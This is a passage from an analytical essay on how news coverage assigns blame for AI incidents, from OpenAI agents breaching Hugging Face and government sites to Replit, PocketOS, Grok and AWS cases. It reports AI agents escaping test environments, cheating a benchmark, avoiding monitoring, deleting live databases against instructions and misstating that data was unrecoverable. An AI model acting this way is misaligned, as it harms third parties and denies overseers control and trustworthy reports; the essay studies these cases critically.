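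Headlines got shorter as the story spread. The New York Times report by Kate Conger opened with OpenAI saying that two of its models "went rogue", and mentioned the test in the next sentence. The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026) kept OpenAI and both models in the headline. An Australian site ran the same report as *How AI model went rogue and attacked a digital library*, which leaves out OpenAI and one of the models, and calls Hugging Face "a digital library", which readers could take to mean a library of books. Fortune's (2026) long headline on 21 July included the test and the models' aim of cheating on it. By the next day, Fortune had shortened this to a model that "went rogue and hacked".

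The most misleading version was in the Daily Wire, where Wilson's *AI Bot Goes Rogue, Hacks Rival Against Creator's Commands* presented the incident as a mutiny. OpenAI's post mentions no command that the models defied. It describes a technical barrier that they got around and instructions to hack, although Hugging Face was not the target. Wilson's own article quoted the instruction to "pursue advanced exploitation". SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* explained that this meant OpenAI had prompted the model to act like a hacker.

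Plainer headlines were just as short as those that used "rogue", so lack of space does not excuse the word. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* only identify the source of the breach. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) also avoids "rogue", but does not make clear whose mistake it was. The models broke into Hugging Face because they were looking for the answers, so if anyone made a mistake, it was the people who thought the test environment would contain them.

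The articles varied in tone as much as their headlines did. Newport collected some of the more excited lines, including the Wall Street Journal's "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and an AP remark that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, "did warn us". Twitter users had compared Tay to the same film ten years earlier. Within weeks of these articles, other writers were publishing corrections. Live Science denied in its headline that the model had gone rogue, and Scientific American, which had run Cameron's story, followed it with an article in which experts disagreed about the word "rogue".

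OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, reported that the test involved many copies of the models working on separate tasks, whereas early headlines had described one bot or two models. The copies had found a way to leave notes for one another, shared what they discovered and at times called themselves a "swarm". The first note dated from 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI had also not switched on its system for monitoring the models' reasoning during these tests. It estimated that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

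OpenAI's account describes cheating that developed during training rather than a sudden turn to disobedience. In a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to cheat by probing the computer system had become steadily more common, and the training had rewarded some of them. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes during the incident. The agents had learned that cheating could be rewarded, and they seldom gave up. Then OpenAI gave them problems that some of them could not solve honestly. Reporters in July could not have known most of this, but they did know that it was a hacking test with reduced safeguards, which was enough to make "rogue" a poor summary.

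### The disclosures of September 2026

After the break-in, OpenAI began reviewing what its models had done in other tests and in training, and several new stories followed in September. The first came from outside researchers, who reported on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) makes it sound as if the agents seized an active site, but the wiki was nearly abandoned, with about twenty edits in the previous decade.

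On 16 September OpenAI described six more incidents. In one, an unreleased model had added instructions to its own notes to ignore its constraints. The Daily Beast's *AI Goes Rogue in Terrifying New Incident* reduced the six incidents to one. Its headline didn't name OpenAI, and the line beneath called the company only "a tech giant". The article quoted the most theatrical of the model's notes, about being "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots", but did not explain what the model had been working on.

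The Australian case was more serious. On 23 September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government portal for data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* dates the intrusion to 18 June and OpenAI's notification of Services Australia to 10 September. OpenAI had found out in August, and its warning went to a general email address, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The agents had not reached individual medical records. On 28 September OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing that its models had "accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to". *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026)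 reported that four agencies were affected.

When OpenAI apologised, headlines led with the company but still attributed the break-in to its models, as in SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) uses the noun "hack" in its headline without naming a hacker, then blames "a rogue AI agent" in the first sentence. At The Record, Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) also describes models "going rogue" in its opening line, but turns immediately to OpenAI's botched response. When OpenAI disclosed a further intrusion on 2 October, ABC News' headline, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026), did not identify the hacker,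 so readers who hadn't seen the earlier stories might have thought OpenAI had discovered someone else's hack.

These stories left out the task too, but in the Australian case the omission had the opposite effect, making the behaviour look less strange than it was. The New York Times had reported that the agents were doing "relatively mundane data collection" and turned to hacking techniques when they could not get the data from websites. Without that context, anyone who remembered Hugging Face could easily have assumed that this was another hacking test. An agent that breaks into a government portal while gathering statistics is more worrying than one that was asked to hack and attacked the wrong target.

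On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used American government websites. In the AP story *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, Huamani and Burke (2026) reported that the agents had "interacted" with the sites "in unexpected ways". The agents had read public information from the Census Bureau and two Securities and Exchange Commission sites. OpenAI found no sign that they had used the commission's credentials or changed its data. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, separately found that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack an Education Department site.

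Editors chose very different verbs for this disclosure. CNA's *OpenAI's models accessed US government websites* (2026) uses the neutral "accessed", which suits the reading of public pages. DiMolfetta's *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (2026) uses "gone after", which implies pursuit and suits the Education Department attempt much better than the Census data. NPR published the cautious AP report under a summary line that described OpenAI as "caught going rogue". The word "rogue" did not come only from editors, because Transluce's own statement described "additional rogue activity", some of which it could not clearly trace to OpenAI.

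The largest number appeared the next day. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said models had escaped from test environments, tried to avoid monitoring and hijacked websites. The headline presents the companies as investigators and does not identify who or what caused the "security incidents".

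Mills reported that the "tens of thousands" of cases include failed attempts as well as successful ones, and tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour as well as events in the real world. She also reported that most of the cases are not known to have done any harm, and that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. She gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs of an experiment that it could not complete without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents. The total is good evidence that such behaviour is common enough to need controlling, but poor evidence of how dangerous it is, because nobody has published how many of the cases were provoked, how many succeeded and how many happened outside a test.

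### Chatbots as witnesses to their own conduct

After an accident, reporters look for the person who caused it and ask why. A chatbot will also answer that question, and some journalists have quoted its answers as they would a suspect's.

In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old autistic man who came to believe, while talking to ChatGPT, that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. ChatGPT's replies encouraged the belief, and he was hospitalized more than once with manic episodes. His mother later typed "please self-report what went wrong", and the chatbot produced a self-critical reply. In a phone notification, the Journal called this "a stunning moment of self reflection" in which ChatGPT "admitted to fueling a man's delusions". *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* points out that the article contained better evidence of what went wrong.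 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, told the Journal that companies had traded off work on a known problem, chatbots agreeing too readily, "against shipping new models".

News outlets have twice attributed apologies to Grok, xAI's chatbot. In July 2025 an NBC News headline read that Grok "issues apology for antisemitic posts", although the statement came from xAI. Newsweek had even less basis for attributing an apology for sexualised images to Grok in January 2026, because a user had asked the chatbot to write it. Ars Technica noted that Grok had also written a defiant refusal to apologise when another user asked for one. The apology was therefore no better evidence of Grok's view than the refusal.

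The Replit case is the most instructive because the system's statements could be checked. Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was testing it when it deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives, although he had told it to make no changes. Its explanation included the words "panicked instead of thinking". Its output also said that Lemkin could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. PC Gamer's headline quoted the agent's confession, "I destroyed months of your work in seconds", and Business Insider's described the agent as deleting the database and then lying about it.

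Replit let an experimental agent change live data, with only a typed instruction to stop it. This explanation is more useful than saying the agent "panicked", because it identifies something an engineer could fix. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. Those who quoted the agent's statement that it had panicked were relying on a source that had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

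Such answers are weak evidence about causes. A language model asked afterwards why it did something usually has a transcript to work from, as any other reader would, but no dependable record of the computation that led to the act. It can therefore give a plausible reason that is not the real one. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. It combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

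The question also affects the answer. "Please self-report what went wrong" presupposes that something did, and developers train chatbots to be agreeable. In Irwin's case, the fault was that ChatGPT agreed too much, so its confession may have been another instance of the same fault. This problem doesn't depend on whether chatbots have minds. People are often wrong about their own motives too, but a reporter can usually check a person's account against their past and other witnesses, and would not expect the same person to give the opposite account five minutes later.

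Records made at the time are better evidence. In its August account, OpenAI published extracts from the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working on a problem, along with notes the agents had left one another. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then "Yet goal solution". Nobody had asked it to explain itself, and investigators could compare the text with what the agent did next. The evidence is still imperfect, because a chain of thought can leave out what drove a decision and OpenAI chose which extracts to publish. But two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

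### Where "rogue" is partly right

Some critics of these stories have overcorrected. Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no "rogue" AI agents* that "rogue" implies an independent decision to do something forbidden, and that nothing suggests OpenAI's agents had been forbidden to hack. He was writing about the September disclosures, before OpenAI apologised. His objection is fair when applied to the agents reading public Census data. It fails for the Medicare portal, which they were not authorised to enter, and for Hugging Face, where OpenAI had tried to keep the models off the internet and they found a way around the barrier. Higgins also relied on the line in the Axios report about tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, but Mills had written that only some of the testing was meant to do this.

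In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, two experts looking at the same facts disagreed about whether the agent had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said it had not: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and did not imply malice. He added that breaking into another company was clearly an unacceptable way to complete the task. Hobbhahn has the stronger argument. OpenAI asked for a solution to a set exercise, and a student who steals the answer sheet has not simply done what the teacher asked. His sense of "rogue" is close to what researchers mean by misalignment, but most newspaper readers have learned the word from films and spy novels, where rogues knowingly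 betray someone.

In Live Science, an expert compared the test to sending a dog to fetch a ball and leaving the garden gate open. The comparison fits the motive, since the dog wants only the ball, but OpenAI had shut the gate. A closer comparison would be a dog that learned to work a faulty latch, because the models got out through a software flaw that nobody, including the software's maker, had known about.

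Whether OpenAI should have foreseen this is harder to settle. On 20 July, the day before it admitted to the break-in, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which reported new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. But Newport cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that some staff were unsurprised. It appears that people inside the company expected some kind of escape, but that nobody predicted this route or victim.

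The agents also did not all behave alike, so their instructions alone did not determine what each one did. Some agents that came across the shared notes refused to join in. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another tried to stop a transfer of private data. OpenAI's choices still mattered a great deal. When its researchers repeated the test with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

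## Stories that blame users, operators or employees

OpenAI did not explain until late August how its own choices had contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. Reporters rarely wait that long for an explanation when a person was close to the failure. The company usually speaks first because it has the records, and it often points to something a user or employee did, as Microsoft did when it cited a "coordinated attack" on Tay. That act is also easy to describe, because somebody typed a command or looked away at a particular moment. The design choices behind an accident are harder to see, because engineers may have made them years earlier and they don't show up on video.

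Coverage of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania followed this pattern. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) traces the coverage to press releases from the plant's managers, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator. The Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story opened with operators who "could not tell what was happening in the reactor", and only mentioned at the end that control rooms were often badly designed. The operators had made things worse by shutting off emergency pumps. But no instrument directly showed them the level of the cooling water, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

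### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human nearest to the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. This differs from ordinary scapegoating because the way the system is set up directs fault to the operator, whether or not anyone is trying to shift it.

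Her example is from aviation, where regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. Decades of research have found that people handle such sudden handovers badly, and that their flying skills fade when software does most of the flying. In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

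Companies can also assign blame to users before anything goes wrong. In 2015 Elon Musk described Tesla's Autosteer software as "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", but added that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. Blame may even fall on people who weren't using the system. In its accident records, Google attributed nearly all of its self-driving cars' collisions to other drivers, but a surprising number of those drivers had hit the Google car from behind. Elish suggests that the Google cars may have been driving more cautiously than the other drivers expected.

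Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and a New York Times headline attributed a death to "Computer Mistake". The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form in the immediate aftermath of a widely reported accident. She explains how they form, but she chose famous cases and did not sample the coverage, so her work cannot show how often they do.

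### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The first headlines made the car the actor, as in the New York Times' "Self-Driving Uber Car Kills Pedestrian in Arizona, Where Robots Roam". Tempe's police chief then told the San Francisco Chronicle that Herzberg "came from the shadows" and that Uber was probably not at fault, though she would not rule out charges against Vasquez. Police released one video clip of the road and another of Vasquez looking down until the last moment. Websites and television stations replayed the clips repeatedly, and the coverage soon presented Vasquez as the cause.

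In May, Fortune (2018) reported preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, but Uber had disabled the automatic braking system, and neither clip could show this.

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the full sequence. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. It never predicted her path correctly. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid one. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the safety driver instead. Uber had also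 deactivated Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, and had removed the second operator who used to ride in its test cars.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and they named her distraction as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, and its failure to guard against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. They also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs. They did not list the "shadows" as a factor. Street lights lit the road, and five of the six near the site were working.

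Headlines about the final report emphasised Uber's role, as in Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) and IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). This reversed the order of the formal findings, which put Vasquez first, and the NTSB states that it does not assign blame. But its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, had encouraged that reading by calling the actions of both the operator and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem". Visual Expert, a consultant's site, criticises the agency for describing Uber's failings at length and then naming Vasquez as the probable cause.

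Vasquez faced much harsher legal consequences than Uber. An Arizona prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* describes Herzberg as "jaywalking" and then mentions that Uber reportedly settled with her family.

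Vasquez only partly fits Elish's concept. She had a brake, a steering wheel and a single task, which gave her much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island had, and she chose to watch a show. But the NTSB considered her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber had good reason to expect that some operator would stop watching the road. She deserved some of the blame, but she was the only one held criminally liable.

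### xAI's two explanations for Grok

A company can also blame an employee who is never publicly identified. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each user's message. xAI did not name the person or give a motive.

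TechCrunch wrote in its headline that xAI "blames" the modification, which presented the explanation as the company's claim. It also noted that xAI had given a similar explanation before. In February, an xAI executive blamed a recent hire from OpenAI for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

Even if the explanation was true, it did not clear xAI of blame. The company admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, and promised extra checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's prompts. Whoever made the change at 3:15 a.m. may well deserve blame, but xAI had apparently left one person able to alter what Grok told the public.

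After Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in July, Musk put blame on users, writing that the chatbot had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". The BBC's headline, "Musk says Grok chatbot was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler", attributes the claim to Musk but gives no other explanation. The Guardian's headline, "Musk's AI firm forced to delete posts praising Hitler from Grok chatbot", makes the company the subject.

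Some users had certainly baited Grok. But xAI had promised in May to publish Grok's prompts, so reporters could read them, and The Verge had already reported a new instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 12 July xAI explained further that a software update had given Grok old instructions for 16 hours, including instructions to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. Musk was right that Grok had been too compliant, but he didn't mention that xAI had instructed it to be.

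### Amazon and "user error"

In February 2026 Amazon applied the same argument to its own engineers. The Financial Times had reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Its unnamed sources said that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It added that the disruption had affected only the service customers use to track their cloud spending, and only in one region.

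GeekWire noted that the original story had already included the "user error" defence, which Amazon presented as a correction. The factual dispute was over whether a second outage had affected AWS. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson later explained that the outage had happened in another part of Amazon.

The two sides mostly disagreed about what to emphasize in the December outage. Amazon argued, correctly, that excessive permissions can cause the same trouble with any tool, or with none, but they are more dangerous when the tool can act without asking for approval. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that Amazon's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as an operator and needed nobody else's approval. Amazon made peer review mandatory for such access only after the outage. A senior AWS employee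 told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

"User" is also an odd word here. The users were Amazon's engineers, running Amazon's tool on Amazon's systems, and management had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The phrase "user error" therefore kept the blame inside the company but directed it away from Kiro, which Amazon also sells to customers.

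Editors took sides in their headlines on whether AI caused the AWS outage. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* presents a denial as confirmation, though the article says that Amazon was "denying" a report. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* assumes that AI was the cause. The Standard, a Hong Kong paper, used only a few more words to attribute the claim that AI caused the outage to the Financial Times and the denial to Amazon.

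A second round followed in March, over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of them, and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its claims. It conceded that in one case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The same statement said the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept when the bad advice came from an AI tool. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) joked about how quickly Amazon issued corrections to the newspaper's reporting.

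Amazon responded publicly, which is unusual. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from press reports, and found that only 48 had an official response on file. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no responses, even though it was obvious whom to ask. The database is not a representative sample, and its editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so the true response rate may be higher.

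### The PocketOS deletion

Several companies were involved in the loss of PocketOS's database in April 2026, and each could plausibly blame another. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. The day after the loss, its founder, Crane, published a long account on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to this account, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume holding live customer data at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

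Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, and blamed Railway even more. He left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. He found little fault with PocketOS, explaining that he had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had first replied to him that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". A few days later Cooper told ABC News that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed it to do anything (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). That phrase places blame on the agent ("rogue") and PocketOS ("customer") but not on Railway.

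In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's engineering blog, Abdelwahab conceded that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same command sent by a program deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the delay for programs too.

The two primary accounts conflict in places. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds, but admitted that the steps for creating a token didn't make clear which to choose. Railway should know what tokens it offers, so Crane was probably wrong that narrower ones didn't exist, but his complaint about the lack of warning stands. Crane also believed that the backups were gone, but Railway had kept separate copies offsite and restored the data within days. Headlines about an agent that wiped a company's data "and all backups"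 therefore reflected what Crane could see that weekend.

Most of the coverage blamed the agent anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* had a "goes rogue" headline above a story about a founder who blamed two companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* did the same, although it also reported that many users on X blamed PocketOS. Leib wrongly called Cursor a Railway product, confusing two of the companies that readers needed to tell apart. The OECD's partly AI-generated entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributed the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision".

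Crane's strongest evidence against the agent was its written "confession" that it had broken every rule it was given. Futurism and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* both cautioned readers about this self-diagnosis, which deserved no more trust than the Replit agent's. The confession quotes two rules. The agent broke the first, never to guess, by assuming that the deletion would affect only the test environment. The second forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code. It did not literally cover the deletion, because the agent deleted storage through a different system, but a sensible employee would have seen that the same caution applied.

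Some criticism of PocketOS was also too simple. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to the live system, but by Crane's account nobody made that decision. Someone left a powerful token where the agent could find it, which is ordinary carelessness. PocketOS also relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted along with the volume. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, observes that the agent broke its instructions but stayed within its access. Much of the blame therefore falls on PocketOS and Railway, because access determined how much damage a bad guess could do. Cursor and Anthropic remain responsible for a product that guessed when it should have asked, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire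 database gets their data* (2026).

### Telling misuse from foreseeable use

Companies are sometimes right to blame users. People organised to make Tay post Nazi slogans, and others asked Grok for sexualised pictures of women who had not consented. No developer can anticipate every trick. Customers also decide which systems an agent can reach, and they would have less reason to be careful if every story blamed the developer. But a company being sued has an interest in alleging misuse, as OpenAI did in the case of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Early news stories seldom contain the evidence needed to judge whether such a claim is accurate.

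The most useful evidence is a full log of what the person asked for. Crane's post included the delete command and the agent's later explanation, but not the whole session. Amazon's statement on Kiro omitted the engineers' instructions. "User error" is a fair description if the engineers told Kiro to rebuild the environment, but not if they asked for a small repair.

How much blame a user deserves also depends on how hard they had to work to produce the failure. If investigators repeat the task with ordinary requests and the system fails again, the failure did not require misuse. For Grok in July, the obvious test would have been to send it the same posts with and without the instructions xAI had added.

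Repairs made afterwards show who was able to prevent the harm. Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and let Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own software. That does not prove Uber was careless, since people learn from accidents, and American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence. Warnings from before the accident are better evidence of carelessness. Crane claimed that Railway's customers had been asking for more limited tokens for years, which a reporter could check on the company's public forum. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators, and reviewing video from a few shifts would have shown whether Vasquez was the only one looking at a phone.

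## Stories that blame the company

Blaming a company takes more reporting than blaming an AI system or a user. A reporter can write "AI assistant deletes 4,000 hotel bookings" knowing only what happened. To blame the hotel chain, the reporter has to show that the chain had a duty to protect the bookings, that it knew or should have known the assistant might delete them, and that it failed to take an available precaution that would have prevented the loss.

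The duty is clear in this example, because guests were relying on the chain to keep their rooms. The precaution is also clear, since backups are cheap. It is harder to establish what the chain knew. The story is much stronger if the software's manual warned of mass deletions and a manager had read it. Backups also might not have prevented the harm, because a monthly backup might have missed most of the 4,000 bookings.

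Courts ask similar questions in negligence cases, and companies contest the same points. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's request that a Florida federal court dismiss a suit claiming that ChatGPT encouraged a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans, and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. If the court accepts these arguments, the suit cannot establish knowledge, duty or a link to the harm.

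### Where the evidence comes from

Once a conversation is public, anyone can see that a chatbot gave dangerous advice. Evidence of what the company knew beforehand is usually in its own files, which reporters can often learn about most easily from court filings. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is normally public and often quotes messages or internal records. American law generally protects reporters who summarise a complaint fairly, even if its claims later prove false.

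In November 2025, for example, lawyers sued OpenAI on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reported their claim that the company had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. The claim is weaker evidence than the warnings themselves would be, because those would show who wrote them, when, and how serious the writers thought the problem was.

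Families suing over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 allege that OpenAI failed to tell the authorities about the shooter after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). If they are right, OpenAI had a record of the risk from this particular person before the attack, and the precaution it failed to take was reporting her to the police.

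Reporters also get internal documents through leaks or through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant records. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the people suing OpenAI will seek its safety evaluations. Former employees can explain what such documents meant inside the company, as Miles Brundage did when he told the Wall Street Journal about trading off safety work against new releases. But former employees may have fallen out with the company, or left before it made the decision in question. Tests by outside groups, such as Transluce, can show that a failure is real and repeatable, but not what the company knew about it.

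Companies sometimes provide the evidence against themselves. On 14 October 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face break-in, eight state attorneys general sued the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions, and that Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. The states also rely on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. A broken public promise is useful to reporters because it suggests that the company recognised a duty, and they may be able to check it without a leak.

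### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death among their claims.

The complaint alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged Adam to take his life and given him information about how to do it. To show that OpenAI knew of the danger, the complaint said the company's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, it also said that OpenAI could "identify and stop dangerous conversations" and used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about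 self-harm. The comparison makes the missing safeguard look like a choice, but it is less conclusive than it seems because refusing to reproduce a song is simpler than deciding how to answer someone in distress.

OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This supported part of the parents' case but didn't show when OpenAI had discovered the weakness.

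Early stories carefully attributed the claims. The Los Angeles Times (2025) wrote that the parents were "alleging" them in a lawsuit of nearly 40 pages, and quoted the lawsuit's statement that "ChatGPT pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place". Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach'* (2025) put its most striking phrase in quotation marks, and its headline named OpenAI as the defendant. The New York Times headline, "A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In", did not mention the company or the lawsuit.

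"Friend" and "coach" are human roles, and the complaint makes ChatGPT the subject of active verbs. Such wording tended to draw attention away from the company in the "rogue" stories, but here it can support the case against OpenAI, because the lawsuits treat the chatbot's human-like manner as one of the product's faults. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) later joined the Raine case to eleven similar ones, and a motion filed with it objects to "anthropomorphic mannerisms calibrated to convey human-like empathy". "Calibrated" implies that somebody at OpenAI did the calibrating. A count of human-like wording could therefore give the same score to a story that excuses a company and one that accuses it.

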